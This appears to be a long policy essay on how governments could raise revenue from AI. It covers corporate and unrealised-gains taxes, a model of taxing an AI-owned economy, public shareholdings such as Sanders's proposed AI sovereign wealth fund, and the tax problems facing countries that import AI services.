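Even a developer that became profitable could pay very little tax for some years. If it had $10 billion in taxable profit and enough past losses, it could offset $8 billion and would owe 21% of the remaining $2 billion, which is $420 million, or 4.2% of its profit. Some of its spending becomes other companies' taxable income. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Microsoft paid federal tax at a rate of 2.4%.

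### Gains that owners do not realise

When a company pays little tax and keeps its profits, the state can still tax its owners, but usually only when they sell their shares. If American owners die before selling, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point, though estate tax may apply. Wamhoff and colleagues say that very rich investors often arrange to receive most of their income as gains on unsold assets, but don't estimate how much tax this avoids.

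Delaying or avoiding tax on gains can greatly increase how much an owner keeps. Suppose someone owns $1 million of AI shares that grow by 8% a year for 30 years, and gains are taxed at 20%. If the owner sold some shares each year to pay the tax, the rest would be worth $6.4 million at the end. An owner who sold everything after 30 years and paid the tax then would have $8.3 million. An owner who died without selling would leave $10.1 million if the gains were not taxed at death.

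Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax very rich people's gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are harder to value could still wait until they sold, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting. If a listed AI company's value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, a 20% tax on the gain could raise up to $100 billion, more than a fifth of what the federal government collected from corporate income tax in 2025. It would raise less if some of the shares belonged to foreigners, pension funds or people below the bill's wealth threshold. If the shares then fell, owners would expect their tax back, and the government would again have to decide whether to refund losses.

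A wealth tax also applies to owners who never sell their assets. An annual tax of 2% takes a quarter of the income from an asset that returns 8% a year but only a tenth from one that returns 20%, so it is a poor way to target unexpectedly high profits. It also discourages saving, because it reduces the normal return.

Valuation is difficult for any tax on unsold assets. In October, press reports and investors' predictions of Anthropic's valuation ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2.4 trillion. A 2% tax would have cost its owners between $30 billion and $48 billion. A stock-market listing largely solves this problem, but a company could stay private to avoid the tax.

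Wamhoff and colleagues acknowledge that taxing unrealised gains faces technical and legal challenges. They recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backup, since it collects money before profits reach the owners. The corporate tax seems safer for a state that expects much of its national income to go to a few companies, because the state can tax those companies without knowing what each owner's shares are worth.

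### Harvesting an economy that AI systems own

In the AGI-centred stage, the state has to tax the normal return on capital as well as rent. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which one AI entity owns all the capital.

Each year the entity has resources of A for every unit of capital, counting both new output and the capital that hasn't worn out. It spends some on its own goals, which the state cannot tax, and keeps a share γ to reinvest. The state takes a fraction τ of that, and people live on the revenue. If K is this year's capital:

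People's consumption = τ × γA × K

Next year's capital = (1 − τ) × γA × K

The state is like the owner of a forest, who can cut more trees now or leave more to grow. It counts each year's consumption at β times the weight of the year before. With β = 0.96, consumption next year counts for 4% less than the same amount today. Korinek and Lockwood measure the benefit of consumption by its logarithm, so doubling it is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. Leaving out terms that the tax rate cannot affect, people's total welfare is:

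ln τ/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term grows with the tax rate because people get more from any given amount of capital. The second shrinks because less capital is left to grow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate:

τ* = 1 − β

With β = 0.96, the rate is 4% and doesn't depend on how productive the AI is. Higher productivity makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less need to wait. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel out.

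They don't cancel out if people care more about having similar consumption in every year. Korinek and Lockwood give a general formula, in which σ measures how willing people are to accept less now for more later:

τ* = 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ−1)

The logarithmic case is σ = 1. When σ = 0.5 and capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax (γA = 1.2), the best tax rate is about 11%. The table compares the two cases.

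| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax rate | 4% | 10.6% |
| People's consumption in the first year, per 100 of capital | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Tax as a share of that year's growth | 24% | 63% |
| Growth of capital after tax | 15.2% | 7.3% |

A 4% tax on the capital stock is heavier than it looks beside a 21% corporate tax, which applies only to the year's income. Here the 4% tax takes almost a quarter of the income that the entity would otherwise reinvest, and an 11% tax takes almost two thirds. The 11% tax gives people more than twice as much at first, but after about 14 years they would consume more under the 4% tax.

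### Whether anyone could collect the harvest

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the corporate income tax could be the basis for the harvesting tax, since it already applies to non-human legal entities. But governments would have to remove the deductions that now shelter the normal return, which would move the tax away from a cash-flow tax. Doing this too early, while people still owned and consumed most of the output, would discourage useful investment.

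The model leaves out most of what makes capital hard to tax. Its AI entity spends the same share of its resources on its own goals whatever the tax rate, and never hides capital or moves it to another country. If half of the capital were hidden from the tax at the start and stayed hidden, that half would grow by 20% a year and the taxed half by 15.2%. After 50 years, the state would be taxing less than 12% of the total.

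In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) raises a more basic objection to an earlier draft. He asks why AI systems beyond human control would "allow" anyone to tax them, and doubts that taxation would mean much in such a world. This is a strong objection, because a formula for how much to tax is no use to a government that can't enforce its laws against the AI. The model makes more sense for an AI system that a government or nonprofit runs for people's benefit. Korinek and Lockwood note that such a system would follow the same rule by choice, distributing 1 − β of its resources each year and reinvesting the rest.

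Weinzierl thinks that if humans remain in control, taxing capital will be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, despite economists' advice to exempt the normal return. He thinks they do so because such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and he expects this benefit to grow if the owners of AI become extremely rich. He also thinks that when there is plenty of everything, it matters little if taxes discourage investment. The calculation with σ = 0.5 partly supports him, because people who expect to be much richer later are better off taking more now. But in a country where most people depended on the tax for their income, slower growth would still cost them a great deal within a generation.

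## Public ownership of AI companies

A company that reinvests everything it earns may owe little tax for decades, but its shares can become far more valuable in the meantime. A government that owned some of those shares would gain too, without having to measure the company's profit or wait for its owners to sell.

### How a shareholding raises revenue

A state that owns shares can collect dividends, sell some of the shares, or keep them while they grow in value. The table compares a 20% tax on profits with a 20% shareholding in a company worth $1,000 billion today. If the company succeeds, it will earn $200 billion a year and be worth $4,000 billion. If it fails, rivals will eliminate its profits and it will be worth $100 billion.

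| Outcome | 20% tax on profits | 20% of the shares, obtained free | 20% of the shares, bought for $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all profit paid out | $40bn a year | $40bn a year in dividends, shares worth $800bn | Same dividends, $600bn gain on the shares |
| Success, all profit reinvested and deducted from tax | Nothing yet | No dividends, shares worth $800bn | No dividends, $600bn gain on the shares |
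| Failure | Nothing | Shares worth $20bn | $180bn loss on the shares |

If the company reinvests all its profit, the state can still raise $40 billion in a year by selling a twentieth of its shares. The share price also reflects profits that the company books abroad. A tax on profits would be worth as much to the state as the free shares if the tax had no loopholes and the company eventually paid out everything it earned.

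A state can use both methods. If the tax rate is τ and the state owns a fraction s of the shares, it gets this share of the profit:

τ + (1 − τ)s

With a 21% tax and a 20% shareholding, that is about 37%.

For now, a state that wanted cash from AI shares would have to sell some. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he doesn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). If a state owned half of a company and sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would own about 24% of the company after 14 years. Its holding would still gain value if the share price rose by more than about 5% a year.

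### Insurance against falling wages

Economists describe a public stake in AI companies as insurance because it pays most when the state's other revenue is likely to fall. If AI replaces workers, revenue from wage taxes falls while AI shares probably rise. If AI does less than expected, the shares fall but people keep their jobs and continue to pay tax.

If the US government owned $7 trillion of AI shares and spent 5% of their value each year, the $350 billion would replace about 9% of what it now collects from taxing labour. If the shares tripled in value as workers lost their jobs, the same 5% would replace 27%.

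Public ownership of AI companies fails as insurance if AI replaces workers but competition keeps those companies' profits low. The gains would then go to the businesses that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices. A fund with shares in many industries would cover more of these cases. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April could invest in both AI companies and other businesses that benefit from AI, according to TechSpot (2026).

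### Ways to acquire the shares

The simplest way for a government to get shares in AI companies is to buy them. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants. Rinehart points out that AI companies' higher valuations would make a similar stake more expensive. Buying 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $75 billion, and the price would already reflect investors' hopes for AI. A government that borrowed the money at 4% would lose money if the shares returned less than that.

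Companies could also give shares away. This costs the state nothing, but the companies decide how much to give and can attach conditions.

A windfall clause commits an AI company to donate part of any enormous profits it makes, but does not transfer any shares to the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that companies make this commitment while such profits are still unlikely. Suppose a company promised 20% of its profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, but $160 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. Signing has a low expected cost because few companies expect to reach the threshold, but a company that did reach it would have a strong incentive to escape the promise.

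An AI company can change a promise to share its profits, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares.

### A tax paid in shares

An equity tax gives the state shares without asking for the company's consent. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that companies developing generative AI would pay in shares. If a company has N shares and the state is to own a fraction s, the company issues this many new ones:

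sN/(1 − s)

To give the public a 20% holding, the company issues one new share for every four that exist. For a 50% holding, it doubles the number of shares. Because the company pays the tax in shares, it needs no cash, and officials don't have to value the company, which a wealth tax would require.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz see other advantages of an equity tax over an income tax. It can reach tax-exempt organisations and global activities more easily, and it doesn't have to wait for a company to become profitable. Shareholders also have access to information and a say in decisions before harm occurs, whereas regulators often act afterwards. Part of the case for the tax is that it would compensate the public for the writing, pictures and conversations that companies used to train their models. A small precedent is the settlement of a lawsuit against Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company,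 which gave the people it had harmed a 23% stake.

Governments have long collected some taxes in kind. Some Massachusetts towns let older residents work off part of their property tax. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the US Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that made oyster packers hand over 10% of their empty shells. The state put the shells back on the oyster beds so young oysters could grow on them. The Court reasoned that Maryland could have charged the packers money, so it could take shells instead.

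That case supports payment in kind in general, but half of a company's shares are worth much more than a tenth of an oyster packer's waste. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI companies to argue that the tax is a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay market value, and the tax would become a forced purchase. Companies could also argue that the tax is a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states by population, though the scope of that rule is uncertain.

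### Sanders's bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax the largest AI companies in the United States by taking 50% of their shares for a state-owned investment fund. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business.

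A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to an expert on AI safety, one to an expert on managing large funds, and others to representatives of labour, privacy and public safety.

Before the bill's release, The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported that the government would get as many board seats as the other owners. The summary that Sanders published mentions voting shares but not board seats. The fund would get a proportional amount of each class of share, so founders could not keep control by giving it only shares with few votes. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a shareholder majority but could not pass one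 alone.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, bases its estimate of the fund's size on "current valuations" but doesn't list the companies. If half of the shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were each heading for a valuation of around $1 trillion, so most of the total presumably comes from much larger companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet. The estimate is rough because some of these larger companies' AI businesses have no share price of their own.

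The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or just over $1,000 per American at the start. Replacing all federal taxes on labour with such payouts would take a fund of about $78 trillion. Sanders says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it couldn't lose money spent on them. But if AI shares fell by half, the yearly payout would eventually fall from $350 billion to $175 billion, and people who relied on it would bear that loss.

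Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but this would not stop people from founding new AI companies abroad.

The effect on new companies is the more serious problem. Investors in existing companies have already spent their money, so an unexpected tax cannot undo those investments. But the bill would also take half of every later company that reached $200 million in AI sales. If only one of ten $1 billion investments succeeded and was worth $10.8 billion, as in the earlier windfall tax example, investors would have $5.4 billion left after spending $10 billion. Unlike a cash-flow tax, the equity tax would cover none of the cost of the failures. The bill would also give a company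 with $199 million in AI sales a very strong reason to stop growing.

Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like Casar's token tax bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### The voluntary plan

Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in 2025 that the government take a stake in AI companies, and Trump took up the idea publicly in June 2026. He said it would be "almost" a "partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Industry supporters had much smaller stakes in mind than Sanders did, usually 1% to 5%.

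Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Mueller reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks about the stake. Altman wanted every leading AI company to contribute 5%, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

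If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5% of its shares, those shares would be worth $700 billion. Spending 5% of that each year would provide $35 billion, or about $100 per American. This is less than 1% of what the federal government now collects by taxing labour.

No agreement on a government stake had emerged by early December. Gifts are going to Trump Accounts instead. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, will give one share to every active account, and Elon Musk will match it (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). Bessent says that one of Anthropic's founders also plans a large donation (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026). The accounts held more than $9 billion by 1 December (The White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026). They spread ownership of companies, but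 the money belongs to the children, so the state cannot spend it on schools or pensions.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil fund shows what can happen to income from publicly owned assets when politicians control it. Norway created the fund in 1990, and it now holds about $2 trillion. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits spending from the fund to its expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since then. Parliament could abandon the rule at any time, but governments of the left and right have largely kept to it.

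Alaska's constitution has reserved at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties for its fund since 1976, and politicians cannot spend the principal. The fund pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government spending. But after oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could set the amount each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

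Alaska and Norway both preserved their savings, but Alaska did not keep its promise to its residents. Alaska is probably closer to an automated economy, because it has no state income tax and needs the fund to pay for public services. Norway still taxes wages and spending heavily, so its politicians have had less reason to raid the fund.

Both funds also invested oil income in shares and bonds from many industries. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares, and it would lose a vote with each share it sold to diversify.

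### How large the public share would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a basic income of $12,000 a year for every American adult, which is about 11% of GDP. In simplified form, the condition is:

Basic income / GDP = Θ × (1 − c) × (AI rents / GDP)

Θ is the share of AI rents that the state captures through taxes or ownership, and c is the share spent on operating and compliance costs. Nayebi uses "rents" to mean all capital income from AI, including the normal return. In the model, machines can do 42% of tasks and no new tasks appear. As AI gets better at those tasks, rents grow relative to GDP.

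Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate, and c at 60%. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. The threshold varies with Θ^(−0.66), so if the state captured 33%, it would be:

5.6 × (14.5/33)^0.66 ≈ 3.2

The figure of 5.6 has a problem, however. At present rates the state would keep 14.5% of the 40% of AI rents left after costs, or 5.8% of all AI rents. Raising 11% of GDP this way would require AI rents equal to 190% of GDP, which is impossible because no type of income can exceed total output. The table applies the same formula to two sizes of public shareholding, on top of today's corporate tax.

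| What the state has | Share of AI rents captured | AI productivity needed | AI rents needed (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's corporate tax | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| The same tax and 5% of the shares | 19% | 4.7 times | 146% |
| Nayebi's one-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| The same tax and 50% of the shares | 57% | 2.3 times | 48% |

With costs this high, the state would have to capture at least 27.5% of AI rents even if those rents made up all of GDP, so Altman's 5% would not be enough at any level of AI capability. This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI will not fund a basic income unless the state can claim much more of the proceeds. Nayebi also finds that raising the state's share to about a third brings the biggest improvement, and that going on to full nationalisation brings smaller gains.

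Besides owning shares in AI companies, states can capture capital income by investing their reserves. Nayebi notes that Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves, so it captures more of the country's capital income than its 17% corporate tax rate suggests.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it regulates AI companies strictly. If a safety rule reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper and $35 billion a year in payouts. Voters who received those payouts might oppose the rule. Competition policy creates the same conflict. In Nayebi's model, monopoly profits make a basic income easier to fund, although Nayebi stresses that this doesn't make monopolies good for society. Sanders's commissioners would have to promote public safety and fair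 competition while keeping the fund solvent.

Giving the fund non-voting shares would stop the commission from running companies for political ends, but the government would still profit from regulating them leniently. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think small holdings across the whole industry carry less risk of corruption than large investments in chosen companies, because the state has less reason to favour one company over another.

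Officials could also use regulation to obtain shares. In June, Lutnick was discussing a fund for AI shares while leading the administration's export controls on Anthropic's models. Mueller suggests that those controls could become a step towards public ownership. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's 5% proposal became public days after the government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The timing doesn't prove that the delay led to the proposal, but a company that needs official permission to sell its product cannot easily refuse to give the government shares.

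The public's holding could also shrink after the state acquired it. Companies regularly issue new shares to raise money or pay staff, and Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). If new shares made up a tenth of a company's total, a 50% public holding would fall to 45%. If the new shares sold at a fair price, the state would lose votes but not money, because the company would have the new investors' cash. If the company sold them to insiders for less, the state would lose both. An equity tax would therefore need rules on later share issues as well as the first.

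## States that import their AI

Congress could order OpenAI to issue shares to the American public, but few other governments have a leading AI company under their jurisdiction. As Irwin and colleagues point out, American and Chinese companies own most of the best models. In other countries, AI services that foreign companies sell from abroad could replace workers who pay tax at home.

### What happens to £100 of wages

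Suppose a British firm spends £100 on an employee, including its own social contributions. Tax takes about a third of labour costs across the OECD (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*), so say the state gets £33. The employee spends the other £67, and about £10 of that goes to VAT and other consumption taxes. The state collects about £43 in total.

The firm then replaces the employee with an AI service that costs £90. It deducts this fee from its taxable profit, just as it deducted the wage, so its profit rises by only £10. At a 25% corporate tax rate, the state gets £2.50 of that increase. The AI company spends £30 running the service and makes a profit of £60, but Britain cannot normally tax that profit if the company is abroad.

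| Tax on £100 of former wage costs | Employee | Domestic AI for £90 | Foreign AI for £90 | Foreign AI for £30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £33 | – | – | – |
| Employee's spending | £10 | – | – | – |
| AI company's profit | – | £15 | – | – |
| Firm's extra profit | – | £2.50 | £2.50 | £17.50 |
| Total | £43 | £17.50 | £2.50 | £17.50 |

In the last column, competition has driven the fee down to the cost of running the service. The state then collects as much tax as it would from a domestic AI company that charged £90, because the £70 saving is taxable profit for the British firm. If rivals forced the firm to cut its prices instead, its customers would have the £70 to spend, and the state could tax that spending. So a state that imports AI loses the most revenue when the AI is expensive.

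The table leaves out taxes on dividends and on the owners' spending, which would add to the revenue the state gets from a domestic AI company. It also leaves out any benefits the state pays to the former employee.

### Source, residence and profit shifting

A country can tax income earned within its borders (taxation at source) or income belonging to its residents (taxation by residence). The distinction rarely matters for taxes on wages, because British employees usually live and work in the same country, but it matters a great deal for AI fees. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a taxable presence there, such as an office. Wossnig notes that British customers of a provider such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent. A British wealth tax would not help either, because the owners live elsewhere.

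Britain could instead make the firm withhold tax from the fee before sending it abroad. But treaties commonly cap such taxes at rates from a few percent to about 15 percent, and Britain's treaty with the United States sets the rate for royalties at zero.

A local office does not guarantee much tax revenue, because a multinational can shift profits between its own companies. Suppose an AI company's British subsidiary earns £100, spends £30 on running the service, and pays £65 for the right to use the model to a sister company in a country with a 5% tax rate. Britain can then tax a profit of £5 instead of £70, so it collects £1.25 instead of £17.50. Officials can challenge the £65 if unrelated companies would have agreed on a lower price, but developers rarely sell the rights to a leading model, so there is little to compare it with. Irwin and colleagues add that multinationals also reduce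 taxable profits by loading subsidiaries with debt. *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows* (Turki, 2026) reports a study that puts the tax gap for six large American technology companies at nearly €300 billion.

Hosting the servers in Britain would add little tax revenue. In this example, the £30 of running costs would move to Britain, but the profit on the model would stay abroad. If the data centre's operator earned a 10% margin on those costs, Britain would collect another £0.75 in corporate tax, plus some property tax.

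### Wossnig's simulation

Wossnig simulates a whole economy in this position. The model is agent-based, meaning it represents 2,000 separate households instead of one average household. Its accounts are consistent, so every payment is someone else's income and every share has an owner.

In this scenario, half of the workers do routine jobs alongside robots, and the other half do cognitive jobs alongside AI. Machines do half of the tasks at first and eventually do about 95% of the routine ones and 99% of the cognitive ones. A foreign company owns the AI model and collects economic rent equal to a quarter of what the cognitive half of the economy produces. The rent is about 13% of national output and leaves the country as a deductible licence fee. If nobody taxes it, the foreign owner uses the money to buy domestic shares and ends up with about 69% of the country's capital.

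The table shows Wossnig's results for four policies once automation is complete. The column for a 10% rate gives the same results rescaled, assuming revenue rises in proportion to the rate.

| Policy | Rate | Revenue (% of output) | Revenue at a 10% rate | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | – | 0 | – | 69% |
| Tax on robots' income at source | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 64% |
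| Digital services levy on AI | 10% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 51% |
| Withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 30% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 40% |
| All compute at home instead of a fifth | – | 0 | – | 69% |

Once competition has eliminated the profit on servers, corporate tax collects almost nothing from them wherever they are, so keeping compute at home raises no revenue. Before that, while returns on capital are still high, servers at home do bring in some revenue.

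Wossnig concludes that a government should build its policy around the digital services levy, because the robot tax misses the rent. The levy does raise the most at any given rate, but mainly because it also taxes other AI income. To raise 3.7% of output at a 10% rate, it must apply to income worth 37% of output, almost three times the rent, so nearly two thirds of its revenue comes from that other income. Much of that income presumably pays for replacing worn-out chips, which makes the levy partly a tax on inputs, and economists advise against taxing inputs. The withholding tax, which does target the rent, raises only slightly more than the robot tax at the same rate.

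### What the ranking assumes

The simulation assumes a large, lasting rent. Wossnig based its size on research into the profit margins of dominant companies, and acknowledges that leading AI developers still lose money. The policies rank in the same order when the rent is smaller or larger. If AI companies gained more pricing power and produced a growing share of output, the rent could approach half of output, and foreigners could own almost all of the capital.

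The 69% figure also depends on there being no trade in goods. Without it, the foreign owner can spend its fees only on the country's assets, so it buys up the capital stock. If it spent them all on the country's exports instead, it would own none of the capital, but the economy would have less to invest and output would be about 25–30% lower. Wossnig's central assumption is that half of the fees leave as goods, so 69% is best read as an upper limit for a rent of this size.

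The table also assumes that the AI company doesn't respond to the taxes. In a separate run, the company supplies less AI when it keeps less of the rent, and the levy and the withholding tax together reduce output by about a fifth. About 87 of every 100 units of output stay in the country without the taxes, but the taxes reduce total output to 80, so residents would have less even if the state captured the whole rent. This comparison leaves out dividends and the gradual sale of the country's capital, and Wossnig calls the size of the effect illustrative. Still, it shows that the case for the levy depends heavily on how companies respond.

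Wossnig also finds that the levy raises 3.7% of output wherever a company puts its servers, because it applies to income from domestic customers. But a company can avoid some tax by moving its profits on paper. When the owner can book some of its rent in a low-tax country, revenue from the taxes on AI falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. An importing state would therefore do better to spend money on tax investigators than on attracting data centres.

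Competition is an alternative to taxing the rent. If businesses could use free open-weight models that were nearly as good, the foreign company could not charge much more than its costs. Wossnig finds that this reduces foreign ownership towards zero but leaves the state with "nothing to tax". The second conclusion is too pessimistic, because the revenue figures cover only taxes on companies, robots and AI. As in the £30 example, domestic firms and customers would keep the savings, which the state could tax in the usual ways.

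### The global minimum tax

Governments have agreed on a partial remedy for profit shifting, a global minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. More than 60 countries and territories apply it, and the OECD estimates that it raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to CFi.CN's *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026). The OECD found no clear drop in investment or jobs at the affected companies.

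Suppose an AI company books its profits in a country that taxes them at 5%. That country can collect the 10 percentage points needed to reach the 15% minimum through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect them. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can share the money in proportion to the company's staff and equipment in each.

These rules make tax havens less attractive, but they do little for a country that has only the AI company's customers. If the company books its profits from British customers in Ireland, Ireland gets the 15%. In its statement on the latest changes, the OECD (2025) stressed that countries, especially developing ones, would have the first right to tax income generated within their borders. That right raises little revenue when the company books the income elsewhere.

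The rules have also become weaker for American companies. From January 2026, groups with a US parent are exempt from top-up taxes collected by any country except the one where they book the profit. The exemption implements a political agreement the G7 reached in June 2025, on the grounds that US law already taxes these companies' profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown 2026). The United States had by then dropped a proposed retaliatory tax, according to the accounting network RSM. In early January, no other country had obtained the same exemption (Alvarez & Marsal 2026). If a haven does not collect the top-up from an American AI company, only the United States can now tax the difference.

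### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Digital services taxes take a percentage of a company's revenue from local users, which avoids the problem of where the company books its profit. France, Italy, Austria and Britain have one, and Poland and Belgium are working on theirs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026). Britain's 2% tax applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so Parliament would have to extend it to cover most AI fees.

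The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. Canada and India have abandoned theirs. On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed one, and said the tariff would override trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). By then, about half of the OECD's European members had adopted, announced or proposed such a tax (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*).

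Trump may not be able to carry out the threat at once. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he then used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Another law lets the government retaliate after a trade investigation. The government used that law against six countries' digital taxes between 2019 and 2021, setting tariffs of 25% and then suspending them.

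Despite the threat, the European Union is considering a 3% levy on digital services. António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, included it in his 2028–2034 budget plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. The leaders were due to discuss it on 26 November. The levy might raise up to €25bn a year (Euronews, 2026, *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually*), little more than 0.1% of the EU's GDP.

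At that scale, retaliation could easily cost more than the tax raises. Suppose a country sells goods worth 3% of its GDP to the United States, which is roughly the EU's figure. If a tariff stopped half of those sales and nobody else bought the goods, the country would lose 1.5% of GDP. That is more than ten times what a levy like today's raises. But it is less than half of the 3.7% of output that the AI levy raises in Wossnig's automated economy, and Wossnig also argues that the case for accepting retaliation gets stronger as automation increases. However, the United States could also retaliate by restricting access to AI, which would do much more damage to a country whose businesses depended on it.

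### Countries that sell services abroad

Irwin and colleagues divide the world into a "Compute North", which has most of the advanced chips, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. They argue that taxing AI where people use it would give poorer countries a share of the revenue. The argument holds for AI that replaces a clerk in Manila who serves Filipino customers, but not for AI that replaces a call centre there that serves an American bank.

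Suppose the bank pays the call centre $100 and then switches to an AI service that costs $20. The Philippines loses the tax on the workers' wages and spending, as Britain did in the earlier example. But the bank, the AI company and the callers are all in the United States, so the Philippines has no outgoing fee to withhold tax from and no local use of AI to tax. The $80 saving also goes to the bank or its customers, whereas a British firm that replaced its staff would have kept part of the saving in Britain.

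The Philippines would also lose the dollars the call centre earned, which help pay for imported fuel, food and AI. A government with dollar debts would find them harder to repay just as its tax revenue fell. Cheap AI could still help such a country by providing medical advice or teaching it could not otherwise afford, but would not replace the lost foreign currency.

Poorer countries are also less able to tax the AI they do use. Nayebi argues that the share of AI income a state captures depends partly on how well it can prevent tax avoidance and on its place in the AI supply chain. A country with few tax investigators and no chip factories or AI developers is at a disadvantage on both counts.

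### What cooperation and market access could secure

An importing country's main leverage is access to its customers. Once an AI company has trained a model, serving another country costs it only the running expenses. In the British example, the company earns £90 for a service that costs £30 to run, so it would be better off paying any tax below £60 than leaving the market. Britain's threat to exclude the company would be more credible if British businesses had another supplier, such as a good open-weight model. Without one, cutting off the company would probably hurt Britain more.

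Countries that acted together could make a stronger threat. An AI company might give up a single small market, but not the whole EU. A common tax would also remove the incentive to book profits in whichever member had the lowest rate. But EU tax laws generally need every member's consent, so a country that profits from the current rules can block a change.

A global agreement could go further by giving customers' countries a right to tax part of each company's profit. The OECD designed such a scheme, called Amount A, but it has never taken effect. It would have let those countries tax a quarter of a large multinational's profit above 10% of its revenue. Suppose an AI company had revenue of $200 billion and profit of $80 billion. Its profit above 10% of revenue would be $60 billion, and customers' countries could tax $15 billion of that. A country with 4% of the sales could tax $600 million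 of profit, and at a 25% rate would collect $150 million. Britain's digital services tax would raise about the same amount from those sales, but with the risk of tariffs. The $150 million is about 2% of the $8 billion the country's customers had paid, far less than the 43% of an employee's cost that the state collected.

Talks on a successor are at an early stage. In May the G7 said it expected a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In late October countries asked the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

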